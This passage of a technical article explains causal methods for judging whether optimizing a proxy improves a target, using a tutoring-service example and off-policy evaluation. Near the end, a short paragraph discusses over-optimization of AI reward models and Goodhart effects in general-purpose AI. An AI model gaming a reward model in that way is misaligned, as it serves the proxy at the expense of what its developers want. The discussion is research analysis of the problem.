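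On the working server, 60% of students completed the exercises and 58.2% passed. On the failing server, 40% completed and 61.8% passed. If the server mattered only through completion, the difference in passing comes entirely from the extra 20% of students who completed, so we divide one difference by the other:

(58.2 − 61.8) / (60 − 40) = −0.18, or −18 percentage points

These figures come from a version of world C in which the outages stopped only unmotivated students. With a working site, 40% of unmotivated students complete the exercises, and with a failing one, none do. Motivated students return later, and 80% complete them either way. The estimate is therefore the effect on unmotivated students. It does not measure the effect on motivated students, which is −3 points, and it differs from the overall average of −10.5. Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin showed in 1996 that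 the ratio generally gives the average effect among people whose behaviour the instrument changes, provided it pushes nobody in the opposite direction. Making the exercises compulsory would affect a different group, the 500 students who now skip them, for whom the average effect is −15 points.

The log shows whether the outages moved completion. It can occasionally refute the assumption that they affected passing only through completion, but it can't confirm it. Even small violations of this assumption can cause large errors. If the outages gave students free evenings, and this alone raised the pass rate by one point, dividing by 0.2 would turn that point into an error of five points. Had the outages moved completion by only two points, the error would be fifty. Sood and Shah call finding valid and strong instruments "a significant bottleneck", though a company's own past experiments can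 supply some.

A staggered rollout, in which schools get the exercises in different terms, can also work. The order must be unrelated to how the schools would have done without the exercises, and it won't be if the keenest schools volunteer first. With several terms of earlier results, the service can instead use synthetic control, which Sood and Shah illustrate with Proposition 99, California's anti-tobacco programme of 1988. The method finds a weighted combination of states without a programme that matches California's earlier results, and uses it to estimate what would have happened in California without Proposition 99. The service can check how well such a combination matches a school's past results, but it has to assume that the match would have continued without the exercises.

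### Using two traces of the hidden cause

The log may contain indirect evidence of motivation even if nobody recorded motivation itself. Suppose the service has data on which students joined a maths club the year before (W) and which drew up a study timetable when they signed up (Z). Researchers also call such measurements of a hidden cause "proxies", but they are different from the proxy being optimized.

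Adjusting for a trace of a cause is a poor replacement for adjusting for the cause itself. In world C, suppose 80% of motivated students and 30% of unmotivated students are club members. Adjusting for membership instead of motivation lowers the estimated effect only from +36 points to +27.6, while the true effect is −10.5.

Proximal inference uses both traces together. Let 90% of motivated students and 40% of the others draw up a timetable. The service doesn't know any of these percentages, but its log contains the following:

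| | Students | In the maths club | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, timetable | 400 | 75% | 86.5% |
| Completed, no timetable | 100 | 50% | 44% |
| Did not complete, timetable | 250 | 48% | 53.2% |
| Did not complete, no timetable | 250 | 32% | 30.8% |

Among completers, the group with timetables has club membership 25 points higher and a pass rate 42.5 points higher, so the pass rate rises 1.7 points for each point of membership. Membership across all students is 55%. Completers with that much membership would pass at a rate of 44% + 1.7 × 5 = 52.5%. For non-completers, the same calculation gives 1.4 points per point of membership and a pass rate of 53.2% + 1.4 × 7 = 63%. The difference between completers and non-completers is −10.5 points, which is correct.

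The calculation works because motivation has two levels, so membership and passing both rise in a straight line with the share of motivated students. It also requires that timetables be related to passing only through motivation and completion, and that membership be unrelated to completion and timetables among equally motivated students. In general, the method requires a "bridge function" of W and M whose average at each level of the hidden cause equals the average outcome at that level. For completers, the function is 1.29 for club members and −0.41 for others. These values aren't probabilities, but they average to 95% among motivated students and 10% among unmotivated ones.

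The standard way to ensure that the log determines the bridge function is to assume completeness, which means roughly that any variation in the hidden cause shows up in the traces. If timetables were unrelated to motivation, the service would notice, because the two groups of completers would look alike and there would be no slope to compute. But it would not notice if motivation had three levels that matter, or if help from parents were a second hidden cause. Two yes-or-no traces would then be too coarse, and the same arithmetic would give a precise but wrong answer. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that completeness cannot be tested empirically.

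They derive bounds that do without it, and some need only one trace. With timetables alone, the bounds place the pass rate that non-completers would have had as completers between 44% and 86.5%, the rates of the two groups of completers. That puts the pass rate under do(M=1) between 61% and 82%. The true rate is 52.5%, outside the bounds, because the method still assumes a bridge function that is never negative, and that assumption fails here. In effect, it requires the non-completers to resemble some mixture of the two groups of completers. Only 20% of non-completers are motivated, against 90% and 40% in those groups, so no mixture resembles them. The service could not detect this either, because it has no record of who is motivated.

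### Comparing several environments

Data from several schools can take the place of one trace. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, consider environments that differ in how common each level of the hidden cause is, while the process that produces the outcome stays the same. In the tutoring case, schools would differ in their share of motivated students, but a motivated completer would be equally likely to pass in any of them. For a new school where the service knows only the distribution of W, written Q(W), the formula is

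P(g | do(m)) = P(g | E, m) · P(W | E, m)† · Q(W)

P(g | E, m) lists the pass rates by school among students with M = m, and P(W | E, m) is the table of club membership in the same groups. The dagger marks a generalised matrix inverse, which also applies to tables that are not square.

If the timetable rows above came from two schools, the formula would give the same straight lines. In a third school with 45% club membership, it would predict a pass rate of 35.5% if everybody completed and 49% if nobody did. The service would not need any exercise or exam records from that school. The schools must differ enough for the table to have at least as many independent columns as the hidden cause has levels. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show that without this condition the effect is in general not identifiable.

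Comparing several environments can also reveal a confounder. In world A, where the exercises work, completers pass at a rate of 78% in every school. In world B, where motivation explains everything, completers at a school with 70% motivated students would pass at a rate of 84%. A difference between schools would therefore be evidence against a causal reading of the 78%. A constant rate would be weaker evidence for that reading, since the schools might have equally motivated students. A comparison of schools with voluntary exercises also can't show that the relationship would hold if the exercises became compulsory.

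### What do-calculus can settle

Pearl's do-calculus is a general method for finding formulas like the back-door and front-door ones. It has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·), each with a condition that one checks on the graph:

- An observation can be added or dropped if it is irrelevant to the outcome, given the other observations and actions.
- An action can be exchanged for an observation of the same value if no open back-door path connects it to the outcome.
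- An action can be added or dropped if it has no effect on the outcome.

Back-door adjustment takes two steps. Probability theory alone gives

P(g | do(m)) = Σ_h P(g | do(m), h) · P(h | do(m))

Completing exercises has no effect on motivation, so P(h | do(m)) becomes P(h). Once we condition on motivation, no back-door path is open, so P(g | do(m), h) becomes P(g | m, h).

Pearl conjectured that whenever the graph and the log determine an effect, some sequence of these rules turns it into a formula without do(·). *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves this and shows that the rule about observations follows from the other two. Shpitser and Pearl proved the conjecture independently. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) extends the result to effects within subgroups, such as students with a given quiz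 score.

Both results come with an algorithm that keeps the variables that still affect the outcome once M is set and sorts them into groups connected by hidden common causes. Within each group, it repeatedly discards whatever does not affect the part being computed. For the worked solutions, hidden motivation puts M and G in one group and leaves K in another. K's group contributes P(k | m). In the other group, M affects G only through K, which is outside the group, so the algorithm can sum over M to get Σ_m′ P(g | m′, k) · P(m′). Multiplying the two parts and summing over k gives the front-door formula.

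When only M and G are on record, M affects G directly and unrecorded motivation affects both, so the algorithm has no variable to discard and returns FAIL, which proves that no formula exists. The obstruction is called a hedge. *Fast Proxy Experiment Design for Causal Effect Identification* (Elahi, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a larger group of variables connected by hidden causes, in which every variable affects a smaller such group. The paper also shows that an experiment on a different variable may remove the hedge. In its example, doctors cannot safely experiment with two drugs that patients urgently need, but an experiment with an anti-diabetic drug would make the two drugs' joint effect on heart disease identifiable.

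Another remedy is to record one more variable. In *What Should We Measure Next?*, Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026) find that when a proxy and a target share a hidden common cause, exactly two single additions make the effect identifiable, either recording the common causes or recording the mechanism. They also checked more than 469 million cases in graphs of up to six variables where the effect was not identifiable. One added measurement was enough in 92% of cases with three variables and 55% of cases with six. At six variables, 31% of all cases could be repaired only by recording a mechanism and 9% only by recording common causes. These are percentages of possible graphs, not of situations that researchers meet, and they assume that no further hidden cause affects the added variable. Still, they suggest that a team looking only for missing confounders may overlook a repair.

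The algorithm is complete only with respect to assumptions that a graph can encode. It returns FAIL for the server outages because a graph cannot encode that outages never cause a student to complete, and for the club and the timetables because a graph cannot encode that the traces are complete. After a FAIL, a further assumption may therefore still identify the effect.

More importantly, the analyst has to supply the graph. Pearl writes that the aim is to test whether a set of assumptions is sufficient, not to validate them. In an example from Sood and Shah, half of all people are sick on a given day, and 80% of the sick visit a doctor the next day, compared with 20% of the healthy. If we paid everybody to visit, half of the visitors would be sick. An analyst who drew the arrow from visits to sickness would predict 80%, and the log fits that graph as well as the correct one. Similarly, if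 the service draws a graph with no confounder, do-calculus returns +36 points without any warning.

*Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* reduces this dependence on the analyst. It gives a complete algorithm that takes as input a whole class of graphs, which can be learned from data. Learning this class usually requires faithfulness, the assumption that effects do not cancel out. For the tutoring log, the class would contain every explanation of the correlation, so the algorithm would fail.

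### Deciding without an accurate estimate

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that a decision may not require all this. Let τ(x) be the average effect of an action on people with characteristics x. If the action is worth taking when its effect exceeds zero, the best decision depends only on whether τ(x) > 0. The threshold can also be higher. Suppose an offer pays for itself if it raises a customer's chance of buying by one percentage point, and the true effect is two points. An estimate of five points leads to the right decision, even though its error is twice that of an estimate of half a point, which leads to the wrong one. They therefore judge a model by its regret, the gap between the average outcome under the best decisions and the average outcome under the model's decisions.

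Confounding then matters less in some cases. If the bias leaves the estimate on the correct side of the threshold, more data makes the right decision more likely, even though the estimate converges to the wrong value. A large confounded log may also lead to better decisions than a small experiment with unbiased but noisy estimates.

Fernández-Loría and Provost used data from Criteo, an advertising company that showed ads at random to 85% of nearly 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to predict the ad's effect on each user, and another to predict who would buy without seeing the ad, using only the users who had not seen it. On new users, the purchase model was better at identifying the people the ad influenced most, although the effect model had more than six times as much training data. The people likely to buy were also the ones the ad influenced most, and buying was easier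 to predict than the ad's effect.

They expect this to work when outcomes and effects are correlated, when outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and when the model only has to rank people. They add that it has worked badly for customer retention, where some interventions drive customers away. They knew that outcomes and effects were correlated at Criteo because Criteo had randomised the ads. They could not have learned this from the log of outcomes without ads. They say that evaluating decisions still requires effect estimates.

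The argument helps the tutoring service less. To decide whether to make the exercises compulsory, the service needs only the sign of the effect, but worlds A and C have opposite signs and the same log. A biased estimate is good enough only if the service can use outside knowledge to bound the bias, for instance if it has reason to believe that motivation accounts for at most 20 of the 36 points. Ranking students correctly by the effect of the exercises does not solve the problem. In world C, the students most likely to pass are also those whom the exercises harm least. If the service could offer the exercises to only half of its students and chose those most likely to pass, its ranking would be correct, but it would still lower their pass rate by three points.

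Someone optimizing a proxy also usually has to rank actions, not people, and the errors may differ between actions. Suppose the exercises work, as in world A, where completing them adds 36 points. Based on the log's pass rates, the forecast is 67.2% for halving the exercises' length, which would raise completion to 70%, and 63.6% for sending reminders, which would raise completion to 60%. The service would therefore shorten the exercises. If half-length exercises teach half as much, the actual pass rate would be 42% + 0.7 × 18 = 54.6%, below the initial 60%. Reminders would have raised it to 63.6%, as forecast. The service chooses the worse action despite having the exact effect of M on G for full-length exercises, because shortening the exercises reduces the benefit of completing them.

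## Logged decisions with known probabilities

The tutoring service could not forecast the result of halving its exercises because it had never halved them. It can better forecast the results of actions it has already varied at random. Suppose its software sometimes shows a hint at the start of a session, and draws a random number to decide. The software records the information it had about the student at the time, whether it showed the hint, the probability of showing it, and whether the student finished the exercises, which is still the proxy.

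Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. In each round, a system sees a context x, picks an action a with probability π₀(a|x), and observes the outcome r of that action only. The rule π₀ is the logging policy, and the recorded probability is the propensity. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Off-policy evaluation means using such a log to estimate how a different policy, π, would have performed.

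### Reweighting the log

Suppose the software shows a hint in 10% of 10,000 sessions, and students finish the exercises in 300 of those 1,000 sessions. Each session with a hint represents ten sessions, itself and nine similar ones in which the software happened not to show the hint. If the software had always shown the hint, we would therefore expect students to finish the exercises in about 3,000 of the 10,000 sessions, or 30%.

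The general method is inverse propensity scoring. It multiplies each outcome by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · rᵢ

For the policy of always showing the hint, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 in sessions with a hint and 0 in the others, so the estimate is 300 × 10 / 10,000 = 30%.

To see why this is unbiased, let q(x, a) be the average outcome of action a in context x. The logging policy picks a with probability π₀(a|x), so the average contribution of a session with context x is

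Σ_a π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · q(x, a) = Σ_a π(a|x) · q(x, a)

The old probabilities cancel, which leaves the new policy's average outcome. Motivation cannot confound the result, because the random number does not depend on it. The argument would fail if human tutors had chosen whom to help based on something missing from the log, because the recorded frequencies would then not be the true probabilities.

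Reweighting matters most when the probabilities vary. Suppose half of the sessions involve struggling students, who get a hint 16% of the time, and the rest involve students who get one 4% of the time. That again makes 1,000 sessions with hints. If students succeed in 160 of the 800 hinted sessions in the struggling group and 140 of the 200 in the other, the raw success rate is still 30%. The reweighted estimate is (160/0.16 + 140/0.04) / 10,000 = 45%. This is correct because always showing the hint would reach both groups equally.

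### Adding a model of the outcome

A simpler approach, the direct method, fits a model that predicts the outcome of each action and averages its predictions under the new policy. It is biased if the model is wrong. Inverse propensity scoring needs no such model, but its estimates vary more from one log to another. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the log to correct them:

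V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { r̂(xᵢ, π) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }

Here r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted outcome of the logged action, and r̂(xᵢ, π) is the prediction averaged over the actions the new policy would take.

Suppose students finish in 25% of sessions without a hint, and a crude model assumes that hints make no difference. In the original example, where 10% of sessions had hints, the model predicts 250 successes in those 1,000 sessions, 50 fewer than occurred. The corrected estimate is 25% + 10 × 50 / 10,000 = 30%. Even this crude model lowers the standard error from 1.7 percentage points to 1.5, because the large weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole outcomes.

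The estimator also partly protects against wrong propensities. If the software recorded 12.5% when the true probability was 10%, inverse propensity scoring would give 24%. The doubly robust estimate would be 29% with the crude model and 30% with a correct one. In general, the bias within a context is the product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensity, so it disappears if either is zero. When the recorded propensities are exact, the model affects only precision.

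### Choosing the best of many policies

The service may want to search through thousands of rules for deciding who gets a hint. An unbiased estimate for each rule is not enough, because the rule with the highest estimate will often rank first because of luck. Luck affects the estimates most for rules that differ greatly from the logging policy, since those estimates depend on a few heavily weighted sessions.

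Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, handle this by capping the weights and penalizing uncertain estimates. Their method picks the policy with the smallest value of

estimated loss + λ √(variance / n)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one rule has an estimated success rate of 28% with a standard error of 1 point, and another has 31% with a standard error of 5. With λ = 1 the scores are 27 and 26, so the method prefers the first. The justification is a bound that holds, with high probability, for every policy under consideration at once: the true loss is at most the estimate plus a margin that grows with the estimate's variance and with the richness of the set of policies. The method buys a better guarantee for the policy it picks, at the price of passing over some good policies that the log tests poorly.

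The new method did better than plain reweighting on all four labelling datasets tested. On one, where each item could carry any of 22 labels, the logging policy got an average of 3.4 labels wrong per item, plain reweighting 2.8 and the new method 2.2. A model that had seen the correct labels got 1.2 wrong. When Swaminathan and Joachims made the logging policy almost deterministic on another dataset, the new method only reproduced that policy's most likely choices.

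### What the randomisation identifies

The 30% is an estimate of how often students would finish the exercises, which is the proxy. Because the hint was randomised with known probabilities, the service can estimate its effect on any outcome in the log, including passing the exam if results are recorded there. If they aren't, the service can learn only that the hint raises completion, however large the log is.

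Even a log with exam results does not identify the effect of the proxy on the target. Suppose the service offers hints for a whole term to a random half of its students. Without hints, the results match the original tutoring log: 50% complete the exercises and 60% pass. With hints, 60% complete them and 60% pass. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Per 1,000 students with hints | Exercises do nothing | Exercises work, but hints weaken them |
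|---|---|---|
| Completers who pass | 432 of 600 | 432 of 600 |
| Others who pass | 168 of 400 | 168 of 400 |
| Pass rate if everybody completes without hints | 60% | 78% |

In the first explanation, as in world B, motivation explains the whole link between completing and passing. Hints bring in 100 extra completers, 80 of them unmotivated, which lowers the completers' pass rate from 78% to 72%. In the second, as in world A, the exercises cause the 36-point gap, but students who rely on hints learn less from the exercises, which also lowers the completers' pass rate to 72%. Under either explanation, the service can conclude that hints will not raise the pass rate. It cannot conclude that completion is useless unless it assumes that hints affect passing only through completion, which would make them a valid instrument.

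A randomised log that records both the proxy M and the target G can be used to estimate what would happen to G if the service chose actions to maximize M, as long as the log contains those actions. One finds the policy that maximizes M and then estimates that policy's value with G as the outcome. Often the service needs only this estimate, not the effect of M on G.

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, show that optimizing a proxy can lower the target even when the two are positively correlated across users. They simulated a company that picks messages to send to users, with an immediate reaction as the proxy and a later conversion, such as a purchase, as the target. They boosted the proxy for each message, most for the messages that did worst on the target. The proxy and the target had a correlation of +0.77 across users but −1 across the messages' averages.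 The policy that maximized the proxy chose the worst message and got half as many conversions as sending messages at random.

Lee and colleagues also analyzed the log of a real system with five messages. The correlation across messages was −0.80, but the confidence interval was wide. They recommend stopping if the correlation is clearly negative and otherwise running a live test. This caution is sensible because even exact averages for five messages provide only five data points for predicting how a sixth would do.

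### Actions the log does not contain

All of these estimates require coverage, meaning that the logging policy must give some probability to everything the new policy would do. Suppose the service considers a video hint that it has never shown. A policy of always showing the video gives every logged session a weight of zero, so inverse propensity scoring estimates a success rate of 0%. If the service counts failures instead, the estimated failure rate is also 0%, because neither estimate uses any information about the video.

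An optimizer that minimizes estimated failures would therefore choose the video. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that this error can persist even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions at least 60% of the time, the learner may choose it, because each of those actions counts as 0, the best possible reward. Swaminathan and Joachims rescale losses so that unlogged actions count as the worst possible loss, which makes the optimizer avoid them even when they are good.

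Predicting the missing outcomes with a model does not stop the optimizer from favoring actions that are absent from the log. Suppose the service considers a hundred new kinds of hint, each with a true success rate of 30%, and its model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the hundred predictions will be about 42.5% on average. The optimizer picks that hint because its predicted success rate is too high, and the log has no sessions with the hint that could correct the error.

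Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: banning unlogged actions, predicting their rewards, and allowing only policies that rarely take them. They find the last particularly effective, but none of the three reveals what an unlogged action would do. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by breaking actions into features, such as the characters, title position and title size in a film's thumbnail image. If the log contains every feature separately, and the features contribute to the reward in a sufficiently simple way, one can estimate the value of a new combination. However, one cannot tell from the log whether the new combination has a special effect of its own. The direct way to find out is to try it. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The,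 Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses logged data for the actions in the log and live experiments for the rest.

Logs can also contain too few relevant records to help. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate reweighting needs roughly e^D records, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weights under the new policy. If the software shows a hint at 10% of decisions and the new policy would always show one, then D is ln 10 for a session with one decision, and e^D is 10. With six such decisions, only one in a million logged sessions will show a hint every time, and e^D is a million.

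Suppose the service has 100,000 of these six-decision sessions. About 90% of such logs would contain no session with all six hints, and the estimated success rate would be zero. If a log contained one such session and it succeeded, its weight of a million would produce an estimate of 1,000%. These estimates average out to the truth over many logs, but a service with only one log gets a useless estimate. A restatement of the theorem in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) makes explicit that the estimate usually falls well below the truth when the log is much too small and the weights don't vary too widely.

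### Selecting for extreme values of the proxy

An optimizer that compares many candidates will choose one with an unusually high proxy value. Let M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the target, and ξ is the gap between them. Several theorems describe what happens to the average G of candidates whose M exceeds a threshold as that threshold rises. They cover selection among existing candidates, not changes to M itself.

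El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that the answer depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values of G and ξ become rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to gaps that depend on the target. Four of their cases show the range:

| Target | Gap | Average target as selection gets stricter |
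|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of target | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when the target is low | Falls towards its minimum |

A candidate with a low target needs a larger gap between proxy and target to pass the threshold. If the gap is normally distributed, larger gaps are much rarer, so most candidates that pass have high targets. Under a power law, a slightly larger gap is hardly any rarer, and the candidates that needed the largest gaps also exceed the threshold by the most. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with a threshold of 10, the candidates that pass have an average proxy of 16.7 if their target is 0 and 16 if their target is 1, so a higher proxy indicates a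 lower target among them.

When the gap is independent of the target, a higher target never makes a candidate less likely to pass. Strict selection can therefore undo earlier gains, but it cannot push the average target below that of a random candidate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the average returns to this baseline for a broad class of heavy-tailed gaps, if the target's tail is sufficiently lighter. If the gap's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the average target grows without limit. The average can fall below the baseline only if the gap and the target are dependent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the average target falls without limit although the gap averages zero at every level of the target.

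El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, one should not select more narrowly than the top 49%. This is much too strict for normal distributions, where the top 1% by proxy would average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the target, against 0.7 for the top 49%. The rule is too strict by a wider margin in another of their cases, where the proxy and target both have power-law tails and a correlation above 0.9999, and harm begins only at around the top one in four million.

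We cannot distinguish these cases using a log from the middle of the range, because they differ in candidates that such a log is unlikely to contain. Suppose the service scores possible lesson plans, with a target that is normal with standard deviation 1 and a gap that is normal with standard deviation 0.5. In one version, a software fault also adds 20 to the proxy for one plan in a million. A log of 10,000 plans has a 99% chance of containing no faulty plan, so the two versions would usually look alike in the log. Picking the best of 10,000 plans by proxy would also usually work in both versions, giving a target about 3.4 standard deviations above average. Picking the best of ten million would give about 4.7 without the fault. With the fault, it would almost certainly select one of about ten faulty plans, with a target only about 1.3 standard deviations above average.

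Fitting a curve to the logged values does not solve this, because the curve's shape beyond the data is an assumption. Kwa and colleagues had the same problem measuring the tails of AI reward models. Their random samples looked mostly light-tailed, but random sampling covers the extreme tail poorly, so they also searched for text with unusually high scores.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot find the breaking point in advance, because they cannot write down the true goal and so cannot measure the gap. They conclude that developers should limit optimization and regard harm under strong optimization as a plausible default. The argument for a limit is reasonable when nobody can check the target as the proxy rises. The claim about the default is weaker, because the theorems show which tails lead to harm but not how common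 those tails are.

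## Offline reinforcement learning with unrecorded causes

The tutoring software chose hints randomly and recorded the probability. Doctors, teachers and judges don't decide that way. A doctor acts partly on signs noticed while seeing and talking to the patient that nobody enters in the record. Two patients with identical records may get different treatments because one looked worse, and that patient was also less likely to recover.

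Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy for a series of decisions from a log, without running experiments. Researchers use it mainly where experiments would be dangerous, expensive or unethical, and in those fields the logs often come from experts who knew more than they recorded. Much of the work concerns sepsis, an extreme response to infection. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the log may omit an illness such as undiagnosed heart failure. That illness can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and so delay antibiotics, and it also makes the patient harder to treat. An analyst who compared early and late antibiotics would therefore attribute some of the harm caused by the heart failure to the delay.

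Analysts can also create a hidden cause by simplifying a model. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a diabetes model that describes each patient only by a measure of blood sugar. Kidney function affects both the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend and the patient's later health, so leaving it out makes it a hidden confounder.

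### The assumption behind most methods

Most offline methods assume *sequential ignorability*, often without stating it. This means that, among cases with the same recorded history up to some step, the action chosen at that step is independent of how those cases would have turned out under every possible sequence of actions. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment using anything in the record and a coin toss, but not any other information that bears on the patient's prospects.

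If the assumption holds, an analyst can estimate the propensities from the log and reweight the outcomes. If it fails, the weights are wrong. World C, where the exercises do harm and motivation is unrecorded, shows by how much. Treat completing the exercises as the action and passing as the reward. Half of the students complete them, so the analyst uses a propensity of 0.5 for everybody, and each completer counts twice:

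390 × 2 / 1,000 = 78%

In fact, motivated students complete the exercises with probability 80%, so each of the 380 who completed and passed should count 1.25 times. Unmotivated students do so with probability 20%, so each of the 10 who completed and passed should count five times:

(380 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 52.5%

This is the true pass rate if everybody completes. The doubly robust estimator adds a model of the outcome, but this would not correct the first figure, because the analyst would have to fit that model to the same self-selected completers.

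### Bounds without assumptions

Even if the service refuses to assume anything about motivation, the log rules out some answers. As calculated earlier, the pass rate if everybody completed the exercises lies between 39% and 89%. If nobody completed them, the 210 non-completers who passed would still pass and the fate of the 500 completers is unknown, which gives a range from 21% to 71%. The effect of completion is the difference between the two rates:

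Lowest: 39 − 71 = −32 points

Highest: 89 − 21 = +68 points

Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range of possible effects is always exactly 100 points wide, because the log records only one of each student's two possible results. The range therefore always includes zero. The service can rule out that the exercises lower the pass rate by 40 points, but it can't learn from these bounds whether the exercises help.

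### Limiting the hidden cause

To get a narrower range, the service has to assume that motivation affects completion only so much. The usual way to express this is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Let e(x) be the probability of the action given the recorded circumstances x, and e(x, u) the probability given the hidden cause u as well. The model assumes that the hidden cause changes the odds of the action by at most a factor of Λ in either direction:

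1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

With Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. As Λ grows, the range widens towards the one without assumptions. In world C, the odds of completing are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for motivated students and 1 to 4 for unmotivated ones, so Λ = 4.

Suppose the service knows only that Λ is at most 4. Each student's true propensity is then between 20% and 80%, and each completer stands for between 1.25 and 5 students. Together the 500 completers must stand for all 1,000. If n of them count five times and the others 1.25 times, then

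5n + 1.25 × (500 − n) = 1,000

and n = 100. To find the lowest possible pass rate under compulsory exercises, give the large weight to completers who failed. There are 110 of those, which is enough to fill all 100 places, so every completer who passed gets the small weight: 390 × 1.25 = 487.5 passes per thousand. To find the highest, give the large weight to 100 of those who passed: 100 × 5 + 290 × 1.25 = 862.5. The same steps for the non-completers complete the table:

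| Pass rate when Λ = 4 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody completes | 48.75% | 86.25% |
| Nobody completes | 26.25% | 63.75% |

The effect therefore lies between 48.75 − 63.75 = −15 points and 86.25 − 26.25 = +60 points.

Both ends of the range are possible. The lower end occurs in a more extreme version of world C that produces the same log. In that world, all motivated students pass without the exercises and 97.5% pass with them, while 27.5% of unmotivated students pass without them and none pass with them. Statisticians call such bounds sharp, meaning that no narrower range would be valid under the same assumptions.

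The range includes zero at Λ = 4, but not at every Λ. In general the large weight is 1 + Λ and the small one 1 + 1/Λ, and 500/(1 + Λ) completers can have the large one. When Λ is below about 3.5, that is more than 110, so in the worst case every completer who failed gets the large weight. The lowest pass rate with the exercises is then 1 − 0.11 × (1 + Λ). The highest without them is 1 − 0.29 × (1 + 1/Λ), because the 290 non-completers who failed get the small weight. The two are equal when

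Λ = 290/110 ≈ 2.64

at which point both are 60%. Sampling error aside, the service can conclude that the exercises help only if it believes that no hidden cause moves a student's chance of completing them above 72.5% or below 27.5%. In worlds B and C, motivation moves it to 80% and 20%.

### Choosing a policy for the worst case

A service that must choose a policy can compare the worst case for each option. At Λ = 4, making the exercises compulsory guarantees a pass rate of only 48.75%, while leaving them voluntary gives the recorded 60%, so the cautious choice is to keep them voluntary.

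When recorded circumstances vary from person to person, a learner has to do this calculation for each set of circumstances while also searching for the best rule. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, make this practical for single decisions. An earlier method alternated between improving the policy and searching for the weights that gave it the lowest estimated value, which was unstable. Hess, Frauen and colleagues instead use a formula for the worst case. Among people who received an action with propensity e, the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes get a relative weight of e + Λ(1 − e), and the rest get e + (1 − e)/Λ. For the completers at Λ = 4, these are 2.5 and 0.625, which are the weights of 5 and 1.25 divided by the ordinary weight of 2. They then correct the estimate for first-order errors in the fitted propensities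 and cut-off points, and prove that the result has the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have in large samples.

They tested it on simulated data in which they set the strength of the hidden cause and gave the robust methods the correct Λ. The figures are improvements over assigning treatments at random:

| Λ | Ignoring the hidden cause | Earlier robust method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
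| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Protecting against a hidden cause did more harm than good when the cause was weak, but when it was strong, the new method kept far more of the benefit than the other methods did.

Their second test used the International Stroke Trial, which randomised patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To imitate a misleading log, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed the blood-pressure column. The new method learned the policy with the longest estimated survival, and did best at Λ = 24. If the four groups were equal in size and blood pressure was evenly split, the deletions changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of about two, far less than 24, so the best setting was not an estimate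 of the confounding. They could find that setting only because the original trial was randomised.

### Hidden causes over many decisions

A course of treatment involves many decisions, and the weights for successive decisions multiply. If each propensity could be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the weight of a record with 20 decisions could be wrong by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

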